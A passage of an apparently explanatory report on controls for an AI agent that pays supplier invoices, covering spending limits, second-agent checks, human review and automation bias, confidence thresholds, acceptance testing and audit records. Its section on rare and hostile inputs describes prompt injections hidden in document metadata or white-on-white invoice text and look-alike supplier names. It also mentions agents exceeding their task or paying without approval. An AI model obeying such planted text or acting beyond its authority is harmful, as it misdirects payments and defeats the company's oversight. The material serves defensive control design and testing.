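The number of payments would hardly look unusual, because the agent already makes 552 unreviewed payments on an average day, assuming about 20 working days in a month. These usually total $1.38 million (552 × $2,500), so the company would notice the problem much sooner from the total than from the count. A daily limit of $1.8 million would be about 30% above the usual total and would reduce the worst case by $1.2 million. The company should also check its busiest normal days, such as month-end, before setting the limit.

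A daily limit alone would still let the agent send all $1.8 million to one supplier, in 360 payments at the $5,000 cap, so the company also needs a limit for each supplier. A supplier that normally bills $20,000 a month might have a monthly limit of $25,000, which allows only five payments at the cap. Someone who controlled 72 such suppliers could still take $1.8 million. A separate limit on the total paid to new or recently changed bank accounts, perhaps $50,000 a day, would make that much harder.

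In *Internal Controls Over Generative AI*, a Uniqus paper, Chaudhry and Saxena (2026) describe two hypothetical failures that show why a company needs several limits. In one, an AI tool reading a scanned invoice invents a $47,000 freight charge. Nobody notices for six weeks because the charge looks like a typical freight cost and falls below the company's single-item threshold for automatic posting, which was set too high.

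In the other, an agent uses old exchange rates to post 2,300 entries between companies in the same group over three days. One company's accounts end up overstated by $12 million and another's understated by the same amount. The average error is only about $5,200 an entry, so a check on individual entries could easily miss it. The errors also cancel out in the group's total, so a cumulative limit would have to add up each company's entries separately.

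If the company runs three copies of the agent and gives each its own $1.8 million limit, the real limit is $5.4 million. All the copies should count against one shared limit. The gate must also reserve the money when it grants permission, because two proposals arriving together could otherwise both use the last $5,000. Gong and colleagues did not test simultaneous requests.

These limits stop an unusual failure from becoming very expensive, but they do little about ordinary mistakes. If 1% of the unreviewed payments were duplicates of average size, the company would lose about $276,000 a month without reaching the payment cap or the daily limit. The company needs matching and duplicate checks to reduce such losses.

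Tight limits also create pressure to raise them. Emett and colleagues call the gradual loosening of automatic posting "threshold creep". In their example of an agent that reconciles accounts, several people must approve any change to the posting threshold, and staff check a sample of entries afterwards. Uniqus Consultech says the teams running an agent should not be able to relax its limits themselves.

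Telukunta and colleagues propose adjusting an agent's freedom to its record, with an error budget:

B = (1 − target) × N

Here, B is the number of bad decisions the company will tolerate in a period, the target is the share of decisions that should be right, and N is the number of decisions. With a target of 99.5% and 11,040 payments a month, B is about 55 errors. As errors use up this budget, more invoices go to people. If plenty of it remains, the company may let the agent do more.

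The idea is attractive, but Telukunta and colleagues have not tested it, and the formula counts a $50 error the same as a $5,000 one. It also counts only the errors that someone finds, so a poorly checked agent could appear to have an excellent record and earn more authority. A safer version would let the system reduce the agent's authority automatically but require management's approval to increase it.

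### Whether a second agent can approve payments

A company might have a second agent approve the invoice agent's payments. How much protection this adds depends on how often the second agent misses the invoice agent's errors.

Suppose the invoice agent gets 2% of the payments wrong, or about 221 a month. If the second agent catches 90% of these errors, about 22 remain. But if half of the 221 come from a blind spot that both agents share, the second agent misses all of those, about 110, plus 10% of the others, about 11. That leaves about 121 errors, so the second agent has prevented fewer than half.

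Telukunta and colleagues argue that agents built on the same base model can fail together while appearing independent. They recommend using different models for critical work, or checking that the agents fail in different ways. They base this argument on earlier research and did not measure shared errors themselves. Emett and colleagues favour cross-checking between independent models, which they say can reveal inconsistency, bias and drift (a gradual change in performance). They also allow comparison with a fixed algorithm, which avoids the problem of models having similar training.

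Both arguments can be right, depending on the kind of error. Cross-checking should work well for largely accidental errors, such as a misread digit on a crooked scan, if the second agent reads the original document with a different model and different text-recognition software. It will work badly if the second agent sees only the invoice agent's summary, or if both use the same faulty supplier file. A hidden instruction in an invoice might mislead both agents, even if their models come from different companies. Two models may also make the same mistake about when a repair counts as an asset, because they were trained on similar accounting texts.

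If two agents read different invoice numbers from the same document, at least one is wrong and a person should check. Agreement is weaker evidence, because both agents may have made the same mistake. A high rate of agreement doesn't show that the second agent catches errors, since an agent that approved everything would be correct on 98% of the invoices and catch none. A better test is to give the second agent 200 invoices that the first got wrong, along with the original documents, and count how many of the errors it catches.

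Separate logins don't establish independence either. If an approval check only confirms that the approver and submitter are different, one copy of a model can approve what another copy of the same model submitted.

The second agent is most useful if it can hold a payment but not release one. Wrongly holding a payment loses the company some time, while wrongly releasing one can lose it the money. Management might let the second agent approve small payments alone after measuring how many of the first agent's errors it misses.

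### What the 2026 designs have tested

Of these researchers, only Yu and colleagues report testing an authority check with a live language model. They asked seven questions and ran each three times. Their agent analysed investments and submitted trades for a fund with limits on carbon emissions and on the share held in any one company. A separate service stored the limits, and a trade request could not change them. The service cleared the trade that met the limits and held the one that broke them. It then refused overrides from the portfolio manager, who had no right to approve one, and from the person who had submitted the trade, even though that person did have the right. It accepted the compliance officer's approval.

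This is close to what the invented company needs from its payment gate. But Yu and colleagues had not connected a trading system, so the service only recorded the cleared trades. Their attacks included a forged login but no instructions hidden in documents. They acknowledge that the tests show the boundaries can be enforced, not that this design is better than another.

Telukunta and colleagues ran no such test of their CASE framework. They sorted public incident reports and traced 52 of 62 incidents mainly to the control of a single agent and only seven mainly to interactions between agents. Their method favours single-agent controls because it assigned each incident to the first layer that could have stopped it. Even so, the result suggests that a company should restrict each agent before it invests in tools for managing groups of agents. It would also find few such tools, since none of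 the 22 products the researchers examined fully covered interactions between agents.

| Design | What the researchers tested | What remains a proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Gong and colleagues: authority-inference separation | Prepared payments and attacks, without a live model | Protection against stolen keys, tampering with the gate and misuse of the manual procedure |
| Yu and colleagues: reference architecture | A live model, a check on trades and an override rule, without executing trades | Use in a working business and with several agents |
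| Telukunta and colleagues: CASE framework | The sorting of 62 incidents, 22 products and 35 deployments | The controls themselves, including error budgets and the use of different models |
| Song: behaviour engineering | A runnable set of test cases and an invented approval process | Any effect on agents in live use |
| Shariff: authority resolution | Nothing yet | The whole method |

Four of the five designs place the final check outside the model, and the fifth, Shariff's, checks whether a system's permissions match the authority people really have. None of the researchers measured whether a company using their design made fewer wrong payments. Permissions for agents are still a subject of research. In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a group of more than 20 industry leaders, officials and experts ranked developing permission frameworks as the third most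 important AI security priority. Some of the report's authors are employed by companies that could profit from that work.

The invented company can introduce separate logins, restricted access and fixed payment rules without waiting for better evidence, because they are ordinary technology. It probably doesn't need the blockchain that Gong and colleagues suggest for enforcing permissions between organisations, which they say adds less where one institution controls all the relevant systems. The extra checks take time, and one question in the test by Yu and colleagues needed 27 exchanges between parts of the system. Such delays could matter to a trader, but an extra minute won't matter to a supplier who expects payment within 30 days.

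## Checking agent decisions with people and with fixed rules

An agent that stays within its authority limits can still pay the wrong amount or pay twice. The invented company can look for these mistakes in four ways. A person can review every decision before it takes effect, only the exceptions the system sets aside, or a sample afterwards. The fourth way is a deterministic check, which applies a fixed rule or calculation.

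### Choosing a method

If software can calculate the right answer, a fixed rule should check every decision, because this is inexpensive and avoids reviewer fatigue. Uniqus Consultech recommends recalculation or reconciliation wherever possible and reserves independent human review for matters of judgment. How much human review a judgment needs depends mainly on how much harm an error would cause and whether anyone could undo it. Emett and colleagues also consider how fast the harm could spread and how hard it would be to detect.

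| Decision | Can software calculate the answer? | If it goes wrong | Suitable check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether an invoice's price matches the order | Yes | The supplier may not return the money | Fixed rule on every invoice, before payment |
| New bank details for a supplier | No | A criminal may receive every later payment | A person checks every change |
| A $5 million accrual | Partly | The published accounts mislead investors | Fixed rule for the arithmetic, a person for the estimate |
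| A service invoice with no delivery record | No | The company pays for work nobody did | Exception: someone at the site confirms the work |
| The account code for $80 of stationery | No | An accountant can correct it before the books close | Sample after posting |

### What human review costs

At four minutes each, reviewing all 12,000 invoices would take 800 hours a month, the full working time of five clerks. Reviewing only the 960 exceptions takes 64 hours, but nobody looks at the other 11,040. If 0.5% of those are wrong, about 55 wrong payments totaling $138,000 go out each month.

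Checking a 5% sample of the 11,040 after payment would take about 37 hours and include about three of the 55 errors, so it would stop very little of this. Sampling is still useful for estimating the error rate and finding patterns. For example, if all three errors came from one supplier's new invoice layout, the company would know where to look for more.

If a clerk costs $40 an hour, reviewing the 11,040 invoices before payment would cost about $29,400 a month. Clerks who caught 80% of the errors would stop about $110,000 of wrong payments. Full review looks worthwhile compared with no review, even after subtracting money the company could have recovered anyway, but not once the company considers what fixed rules could catch.

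### What fixed rules change

Suppose 20 of the 55 wrong payments are duplicates, 15 differ from the order or delivery record, and 20 have errors no rule can detect, such as a contractor billing for an unfinished repair. If the duplicate and matching checks work, they would stop the 35 payments in the first two groups, worth $87,500. About $50,000 of wrong payments would remain, and reviewing every invoice to find them would still cost $29,400.

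Uniqus Consultech describes a duplicate check that runs before any payment proposal and compares the supplier, amount, reference number and date. If all four had to match, the check would miss the blurred scan whose reference number the agent misread. A looser rule could hold any invoice with the same supplier and amount as another within 45 days. It would catch the scan, but would also hold invoices from a contractor who bills $2,500 every month. If the rule held 1% of the 11,040 invoices, clerks would spend just over seven hours reviewing the extra 110.

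Matching can also catch a duplicate. If the factory ordered one pump and has already paid for it, the order has no unpaid quantity left to match. But a fixed rule depends on its inputs, so the match will succeed if a warehouse clerk records a delivery that never came. Neither rule can find an invoice that the agent never processed. Uniqus Consultech covers that risk with a daily comparison of the number of invoices received from each source to the number processed.

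### How well people spot an AI's mistakes

The value of paying people to look for the remaining 20 errors depends on how many they would find. In the experiment closest to invoice review, *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) showed 2,784 people tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports, each with a figure that an AI had supposedly extracted, and asked whether it was correct. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves and planted the errors. Participants caught 82% of errors in the digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong cell, but only 31% of errors that they had to apply the reporting rules to detect.

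The company's 20 remaining errors are more like the last kind, since catching them also requires judgment. Full review would cost $29,400 and stop about $15,500 of wrong payments at a 31% detection rate, or $40,000 at 80%. A company with good fixed rules should therefore measure its clerks' detection rate before paying for full review.

Beck and colleagues' participants were online workers, who lacked a clerk's knowledge of the suppliers. But four of the seven figures that counted towards their scores were wrong, so they had much more reason to stay alert than a clerk has when only one invoice in 200 is wrong.

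A test described in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) is closer to that situation. The AI company had 1,053 paid testers work with its coding agent and, once per session, replaced a routine permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused the command, while Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic published the result to justify making that check the default. The testers had none of their own work at risk, so people handling their employer's money might be more careful.

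People may also approve an action because they like it. In an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 34 participants decided whether to approve each of an agent's 18 actions in a simulated day. They approved 40% of the requests to do things outside the assigned task. Most accepted an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, perhaps because it seemed helpful. The 40% may therefore include actions people wanted as well as errors they missed, but it shows that a person's approval doesn't guarantee that an agent stays within its task.

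### Whether expertise protects reviewers

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated advice and discount evidence against it, and it affects experts too. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms, some with deliberately wrong AI suggestions. When the suggestion was wrong, correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

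In a pathology experiment in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), wrong AI advice overturned an expert's correct judgment in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. This figure isn't comparable with the radiologists' results because the 560 include cases in which the AI's advice was right.

The strongest evidence that experts resist automation bias comes from *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), which covers nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. The bias was much weaker or absent when specialists did tasks from their own work, and many of the studies that found it used online workers with no stake in the outcome. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the size of the bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and the person's accountability. An experienced accounts-payable clerk may therefore do better than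 Beck and colleagues' participants, but the company can't assume so.

Accounting research is less directly helpful. In a patent valuation experiment reported by the Wisconsin School of Business, managers at companies that used AI accepted a figure nearly 20% closer to the auditor's recommendation when the evidence came from an AI system than when it came from a person. The experiment measured trust in the evidence, not the ability to spot a wrong figure. Gies College of Business (2026) describes two experiments on the opposite concern, that auditors may rely too little on AI-supported advice. *How Does Generative AI Automation Affect Auditors’ Motivation and Judgment Quality?* (Holmstrom and Peters) proposes two experiments on the effects of AI automation, one on auditors' motivation and one on the quality of their judgment in a later audit task.

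### Fatigue and review capacity

In Anthropic's test, about 17% of testers refused the dangerous command early in a session, but only about 5% did so after 50 or more requests. Fatigue or habit is a likely cause, although testers who had clicked through that many requests may have been hastier to begin with. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for agents producing more work than people can properly review. This problem can go unnoticed for a long time because approvals continue as usual until a serious error gets through.

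Sending more decisions to a tired reviewer could make the system less safe. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who became less reliable after 50 reviews. When the reviewer checked all 125 of an agent's actions, 39% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 22% when the reviewer checked only the riskiest 72% of actions. No people took part, and the result follows from the assumption about fatigue, but it shows why a company should estimate its reviewers' capacity before adding more approvals. Turan also simulated an attacker who hides one harmful request among many harmless ones. A criminal could do the same to a company by hiding a fraudulent invoice among dozens of trivial ones.

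The invented company's 64 hours of monthly review seem manageable for one clerk if the work is spread evenly. If half the exceptions arrive in the last five working days of the month, though, the clerk has 6.4 hours of review a day on top of closing the books. The company then needs a second trained reviewer for those days, or a rule that invoices wait until someone has reviewed them. Letting the system approve whatever the clerk hasn't reached would remove the control when the most exceptions need review.

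### What the reviewer should see

Showing reviewers more of the evidence helps them judge agents' requests. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) asked 80 volunteers to approve or refuse agents' requests, half of which broke the user's instructions. In one case, the user allowed an agent to send an auditor only summary totals, but the agent asked to send a file built from individual invoice rows. The request named an approved recipient and looked harmless unless the reviewer knew where the file came from.

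Each volunteer used one of four screens. Those who saw only a short description approved 55% of the forbidden requests. Adding the exact details of the action reduced this to 43%, and adding the original instruction and a full log reduced it to 32.5%. The fourth screen used the same facts but linked the relevant steps and stated their combined effect. Its users approved 24%, although the difference from the third screen could be due to chance.

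The extra evidence took time to read. The median decision took 16 seconds with the short description, 39 with the log and 33 with the fourth screen. Volunteers also approved slightly fewer legitimate requests with the fourth screen (86%) than with the short description (92%). For a clerk, the equivalent evidence is the original invoice, the order, the delivery record and any recent change to the supplier's bank details.

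An account of the agent's reasoning helps people check its decisions less reliably. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, with 12 people each, of how people check an agent's answers. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had looked reasonable. Participants recognized wrong answers as wrong 39% of the time with a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65% of the time with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, though the tasks differed between the two displays.

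The researchers then built a display that combined the list with links to the evidence. Participants found errors faster, but overall accuracy rose only from 73% to 77%, too little to count as an improvement in a study this small. Those who accepted a wrong answer were more confident in it than people using the ordinary display. A clear display can therefore increase reviewers' confidence without making their reviews more accurate.

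How reviewers use the evidence also matters. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 36 people overseeing a coding agent. They missed hidden defects because they ran generic checks, yet they were confident. A clerk would make the same mistake by adding up every invoice without asking whether the contractor finished the repair.

### Making human review stronger

For significant judgments, Uniqus Consultech recommends that reviewers write down what they expect before reading the agent's rationale. For example, an accountant would read a maintenance contract and write "accrue about $40,000" before opening the agent's proposal. If the agent proposes $65,000, the accountant has to explain the difference.

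This method has experimental support. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research in which people relied less on an AI when they had to decide before seeing its recommendation. Explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer was easy compared with doing the task alone. But deciding first doesn't remove the bias. The pathologists in *Stuck on Suggestions* gave an estimate before seeing the AI's advice, yet they reversed their judgment to agree with it 67 times, and 38 of those reversals were wrong. The company should therefore keep the reviewer's original answer on record and ask for a reason when it changes.

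Reviewers also need the power to refuse, and refusing should be easy. Beck and colleagues required some participants to supply the right figure whenever they rejected the AI's. These participants rejected fewer figures and missed more errors, although their overall accuracy did not suffer because they also rejected fewer correct figures. The company could let a clerk hold a payment with one click and have someone else find the correct amount.

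*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends rotating reviewers between tasks and choosing reviewers who don't benefit from approval. A clerk whose bonus depends on the number of invoices cleared is a poor choice. The manager who championed the agent may also be a poor choice, since Beck and colleagues found that people with favourable views of AI missed more of its errors.

To test whether the review works, someone other than the reviewer seeds the queue each month with invoices that contain known mistakes. These invoices are marked in the payment gate so that they cannot be paid. The mistakes should include errors of judgment as well as wrong digits, because a clerk who catches nearly every wrong digit may miss most errors of judgment.

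| Countermeasure | Experimental support |
|---|---|
| Recording an expectation first | Yes, though some bias remains |
| Showing source evidence | Yes, from one exploratory study |
| Stating the combined effect of several steps | Promising but uncertain |
| Allowing more time | Mixed: time pressure made pathologists' errors larger but no more frequent |
| Making refusal easy | Some: people missed fewer errors but rejected more correct figures |
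| Shorter review sessions | Indirect: detection fell as Anthropic's sessions went on |
| Seeded errors | They measure detection; Anthropic did not test whether they improve it |
| Rotation and independent reviewers | None from the experiments described here |
| Small bonuses for accuracy | No effect in Beck and colleagues' experiment |

### Why confidence thresholds need validation

The company also has to decide which invoices count as exceptions. Many AI systems attach a confidence score to each answer, and a company might pay automatically when the score is above, say, 0.95. This works only if wrong answers tend to score lower than right ones. The company can check this by running the agent on past invoices with known answers, grouping the results by score and calculating the error rate in each group. If the agent is wrong on 0.5% of the invoices above 0.95 and 6% of those below it, people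 will be reviewing the invoices it is more likely to get wrong. If the two error rates are similar, using the score to choose invoices for review is about as effective as choosing them at random.

Sending an AI model's low-confidence decisions to a person can't catch the mistakes it makes with high confidence. Yan tested software that used an AI model to decide which of an agent's tools a user's rules should block. It missed 14% of the tools it should have blocked. Sending low-confidence cases to a person reduced the share that could pass without review only to 11%, while unnecessary interruptions rose from 4% to 7%. Only three of the 120 tools had confidence scores low enough to trigger a review.

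An agent's overall accuracy also doesn't show how much review it needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points, but people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's to reach the same reliability. A company with 12,000 invoices a month would have to review 1,152 more of them with the first system, which would take about 77 hours. When choosing between agents, the company should ask each vendor for errors broken down by confidence score, then repeat the test on its own invoices.

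In an example from Emett and colleagues, an entry is posted automatically only if its score exceeds a validated threshold and it triggers no policy exception. The invented company could likewise send every invoice from a new supplier to a person, whatever its score. It should also keep sampling invoices above the threshold, because mistakes with high scores will never appear in the exceptions queue. Emett and colleagues also advise watching for shifts in the scores, which may mean the threshold no longer separates good answers from bad ones.

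### Reading a falling override rate

The override rate is the share of an agent's recommendations that reviewers reject or change. If reviewers never reject a correct recommendation, it follows a simple formula:

override rate = agent's error rate × share of errors the reviewer catches

A fall in the override rate can therefore mean that the agent has improved or that the reviewer is missing more errors. If the company's clerk overrides 48 of the 960 recommendations in January and only 19 in June, either explanation could account for the drop.

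| | January | June, if the agent improved | June, if the reviewer tired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 60 | 24 | 60 |
| Share caught | 80% | 80% | 32% |
| Overrides | 48 | 19 | 19 |
| Wrong recommendations approved | 12 | 5 | 41 |

About $12,500 of wrong payments get through in June if the agent improved, and about $102,500 if the reviewer got tired. A manager who sees only the override rate might give the agent more authority even in the second case.

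Seeded errors can help distinguish the two explanations. If the clerk still catches about 16 of 20, the agent has probably improved, whereas catching only six suggests a problem with the review. Uniqus Consultech also recommends that someone independent redo a sample of approved cases, which shows how many real errors got through. The mix of invoices matters too, because a month with fewer service contracts would produce fewer overrides even if neither the agent nor the clerk had changed.

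## Testing agents before use and keeping evidence for auditors

Seeded errors and repeat checks show how well an agent and its reviewers work once the agent is in use. Management also needs evidence of this before the agent pays its first invoice, and an auditor needs records to check that evidence months later.

### Acceptance testing in five steps

The company first sets the criteria for passing. Uniqus Consultech wants these approved before any test results arrive, because people under deadline pressure will otherwise change them. The invented company might require the agent to handle at least 99.5% of ordinary invoices correctly, make no errors on invoices above $10,000, and send every invoice from a new supplier to a person. Uniqus Consultech would also weight errors by value, so that one $5,000 mistake counts as much as a hundred $50 mistakes. It would reject an agent that makes a new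 kind of error, however high the agent's overall score.

Next, the company builds a library of test cases with agreed answers. Two experienced clerks could work out each answer separately and ask the head of accounts payable to settle any disagreement. The library should contain more large, unusual and troublesome invoices than a normal month does. In some cases, the right answer is for the agent to stop. *CFAgentBench* (2026), a set of test tasks for construction-finance agents, has 278 task specifications that include a step such as making a payment or signing a document. The agent passes only if it prepares that step and waits for human approval. If it carries out the transaction without approval, it fails, even if the transaction is correct.

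Developers will use the library to improve the agent's prompt, so a high score may only show that they have fitted the prompt to those cases. The third step is therefore to test the agent on a held-out set that the developers never see. In *Can You Trust Your Finance Agent?*, Galeone, Park and colleagues (2026) used an automated tool to tune a financial research agent for accuracy. Its score rose 14 percentage points on the questions used for tuning but only 1.5 points on nine held-out questions. With so few held-out questions, the true change could plausibly have been anything from a loss of 5.3 points to a gain of 7.2, so the tuning may not have improved the agent's accuracy on new questions.

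A single run of the tests isn't enough either. Galeone and colleagues ran the original agent, unchanged, seven times on the same 18 questions, and it met between 105 and 123 of the 149 marking criteria. Two consecutive runs differed by seven criteria, and the tuning tool had accepted one of its changes as an improvement because of a gain of that size. In *CFAgentBench*, the best of three agents completed 67% of tasks in a single attempt, but only 38% when it had to succeed in all five attempts. The company should run each case several times and count it as passed only if every run is right.

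In the fourth step, the agent processes live invoices alongside the existing process but can't post entries or pay anyone. Staff compare its results with what the company did. Where the two differ, someone has to check the original invoice, because the clerk may have made the mistake. This shadow run should last through at least one month-end. During the run, the company should also practise switching the agent off, restoring an earlier version and paying suppliers by the manual procedure.

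Finally, the process owner reviews the evidence and signs an approval for the agent to go live. The approval should name the model, prompt and thresholds that the company tested, because the results apply only to that combination. Staff then watch the agent more closely for the first few weeks. If a company already uses an agent that never went through these steps, it can test a copy in the same way and send more of the agent's invoices to people in the meantime.

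### Rare and hostile inputs

The company has to add unusual cases to the library deliberately, along with attacks. An ordinary month may contain no credit note with a negative amount, no PDF holding two invoices, and no delivery counted in boxes when the order was counted in units.

Hidden instructions already turn up in real business documents. In *I Found a Prompt Injection Attack*, Rich Turrin describes a report on bank deposits whose metadata contained instructions for AI systems to promote a particular company. Turrin gave the file to four chatbots and asked which company led the field. Two named the promoted company without comment, a third named it but warned that the file contained hidden instructions, and the fourth gave a different answer. The test was informal and its question was chosen to match the hidden text, so it shows that the attack can work but not how often it does.

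A tester might give an invoice agent an invoice with hidden white-on-white text saying that the supplier's bank account has changed or that the invoice needs no review. Another invoice could spell an approved supplier's name with a look-alike letter from another alphabet. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers used look-alike letters and hidden text to alter one day's news headlines for trading systems, and annual returns fell by an average of 3.67 percentage points.

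The tester should judge each attack by what happened in the company's systems, since an agent can write a sensible reply and still call the wrong tool. The test passes if no money moved, no supplier record changed and the expected alert reached a person. The tester should also repeat each attack, because one that works one time in ten has a 90% chance of failing on a single try. The tester needs 29 tries for a 95% chance of seeing such an attack succeed at least once.

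Even a perfect result covers only the attacks the tester thought of, and filters can't stop every malicious instruction, as eSecurity Planet's *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* points out. The company should therefore also test the payment gate by sending it forbidden proposals directly, as if an attacker already controlled the agent. If the gate refuses them all, the company depends less on the agent recognising a trick.

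### Why auditors can test ordinary software once

The PCAOB's *AS 2201* lets auditors reuse an earlier test of an automated control, called a baseline, if the control hasn't changed. This rule depends on ordinary software behaving consistently. Suppose an auditor confirms that the 2% price limit passes an invoice 1% above the order and blocks one 3% above it. The program will treat the next 10,000 invoices the same way unless someone changes the program, the limit or the data it uses, so in later years the auditor can focus on the IT general controls over such changes.

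The standard doesn't fix how long a baseline remains valid, but the consultancy Protiviti (2022) says three years is generally considered appropriate. New kinds of data can make the baseline invalid sooner. For example, the PCAOB describes a control designed for a file containing only positive amounts, which stops working when credits appear in the file.

This reasoning fails for an agent in two ways. When outputs vary, one correct answer doesn't show that the agent will repeat it, so the auditor has to estimate an error rate from many cases. And when a vendor hosts the model, the vendor can change it even if the company's controls over program changes work perfectly. The PCAOB considers the baseline approach especially suitable for purchased software when changes are unlikely, for example because the vendor doesn't let customers modify the code. The vendor of a hosted model can change it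 at any time, even though customers can't.

Some vendors let a company keep the model at one version, so the company can show that the model hasn't changed. This doesn't make the answers repeatable. The agents in *CFAgentBench* ran at the setting meant to minimise randomness, and the best one still failed to repeat 43% of its successes.

If an auditor can rely on one-time tests of the matching program, the duplicate check and the payment gate, the agent's accuracy matters less for the risks those controls cover. It still matters for account codes and other judgments that no rule checks.

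*AS 2201* requires an auditor to test a control directly. The auditor can't conclude that the control works just because no one has found errors in the accounts since the company started using the agent.

### How many correct cases are enough

Suppose an agent gets a share *p* of its invoices wrong. The chance that one randomly chosen invoice is right is 1 − *p*, and the chance that *n* independent ones are all right is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest error rate that is reasonably consistent with a sample containing no errors, set that chance to 5% and solve for *p*:

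upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. The result is a 95% upper bound, meaning that if the true error rate were higher, fewer than 5% of such samples would be free of errors.

| Cases tested, all correct | Upper bound on error rate | Wrong payments a month at that rate, out of 11,040 | Value at $2,500 each |
|---|---|---|---|
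| 25 | 11.3% | About 1,250 | $3.1 million |
| 60 | 4.9% | About 540 | $1.3 million |
| 300 | 1.0% | About 110 | $275,000 |
| 598 | Just under 0.5% | About 55 | $138,000 |

An agent that handles all 25 invoices in a sample correctly could still get one payment in nine wrong. The company needs 598 correct cases to support its target of 99.5% accuracy. Checking them would take a clerk about 40 hours, at four minutes each.

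Even an agent with a true error rate of 0.1% has only a 55% chance of passing this test by getting all 598 cases right. A test of 947 cases that allows one error supports the same 0.5% limit, and the same agent would pass it about 76% of the time. The company has to choose the number of cases and the number of errors allowed before it starts. If it keeps adding cases after an error until the results look acceptable, the test no longer provides 95% confidence.

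The formula also rests on assumptions that a real test can easily break:

- **The cases are a random sample of the invoices the agent will handle.** The library doesn't qualify, because the company filled it with difficult cases. It is good for finding weaknesses, but the error rate needs a separate random sample. Neither can put a limit on attacks, because criminals choose what they send.
- **The cases are independent.** If 300 invoices come from one supplier and share a layout, the agent may get all of them right for the same reason. Repeated runs of one invoice aren't independent either. In *CFAgentBench*, an agent with an independent 67% chance on every attempt would have succeeded five times running on only about 14% of tasks. The actual figure was 38%, probably because the agent found some tasks reliably easy and others reliably hard.
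- **The checker finds every error.** If the clerk catches only 80% of them, 598 apparently correct cases support a bound of about 0.6%. At the 31% detection rate that Beck and colleagues found for errors requiring judgment, the bound is about 1.6%.
- **The agent and the mix of invoices stay the same.** The bound describes the version that the company tested, on the kinds of invoices it received at the time.

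Because of the last assumption, the count restarts when the agent changes. Suppose version 1 handled 598 cases correctly and the vendor then replaced the model. After version 2 handles its first two invoices correctly, its bound is 78%. The earlier results are still of some use if the change was small, but the formula doesn't show how many of them to carry over.

Restarting doesn't have to take another 40 hours, because the company already has the right answers for the original 598 invoices. It can run the new version on them and ask a clerk to look only at the differences. This works as long as no developer has used those invoices for tuning and they still resemble incoming invoices.

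### What a record of one action must hold

Ren and colleagues propose that records should let a reviewer reconstruct a single decision without asking the agent. They checked studies of trading agents for five elements of such a record, and no study had more than three. The record for the $2,500 pump might contain the following.

| What to keep | Example | What it lets a reviewer establish |
|---|---|---|
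| Inputs | The original PDF, and the order and delivery record as they stood that day | Whether the agent read the invoice correctly |
| Versions | Model, prompt, thresholds and text-recognition software | Which other payments came from the same set-up |
| Tools used | Each call in order, with what the agent sent and what came back | Whether the agent looked at the delivery record |
| Proposal | Pay $2,500 to the pump supplier and charge it to equipment | What the agent wanted to do |
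| Checks | Results of the match, duplicate check and payment gate, with the version of each rule | Whether the controls worked |
| Approvals | The mandate in force, or the person who approved the payment and when | Who authorised it |
| Outcome | Bank reference, ledger entry and any later correction | What happened to the money |

Gong and colleagues separate evidence that exists before an agent acts from evidence that exists afterwards. An auditor checking a payment needs both, because a bank receipt doesn't show that anyone authorised the payment, and an approval doesn't show that the supplier received the right amount.

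An incomplete log can look normal. In *DFAH-Bench*, Khatchadourian (2026) ran agents 48 times on invented reconciliation tasks, then deleted some or all of the tool calls from copies of the logs. Because the same calls were missing every time, the logs from repeated runs still matched each other exactly. A format check accepted all the damaged logs, and a check for required tools caught half of them. Comparing each log with a separate record, made as each tool finished, caught them all. The invented company can similarly compare the agent's log with the payment gate's records and the bank statement. If the bank made 11,040 payments and the log holds 11,020, someone has to explain the 20 missing from the log.

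Besides keeping all the files, a company needs to make clear which ones belong together. In *Reliable Before Profitable* (2026), an AI model acted as the auditor and searched the records of 44 runs of a system that develops trading strategies. It found all the evidence requested when the records were organised by stage and linked. It found 43% when the same files were unorganised, and 28% when it had only the final outputs. The number of lookups was limited, so a human auditor who searched for longer might find more, but would charge for the extra time.

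The researchers could also replay all 44 decisions from the organised records, but none from the other two versions. The replay reran the fixed checks on the AI's saved proposal, so the AI didn't have to produce the same answer twice. A company can rerun its payment gate's checks in the same way, even after a vendor has withdrawn the model. Uniqus Consultech warns that a withdrawn version may be impossible to run again, so the old records have to be sufficient on their own.

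The agent must not be able to edit its own log. Ren and colleagues report that US broker-dealers have to keep electronic records either in storage that no one can overwrite or with an audit trail that can recreate any altered original. That rule doesn't apply to a manufacturer, but it is a sensible model. Emett and colleagues list confidence scores among the information worth storing, and KPMG adds that scores, dashboards and logs need validation before anyone uses them as evidence.

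### Why an agent's explanation is weak evidence

An agent can give a fluent reason for every payment, but Ren and colleagues treat that reason as a claim to test. They rank it lowest of five kinds of audit evidence, below internal logs, repeat tests, inspection of the model's inner workings and outside confirmation, such as a broker's statement.

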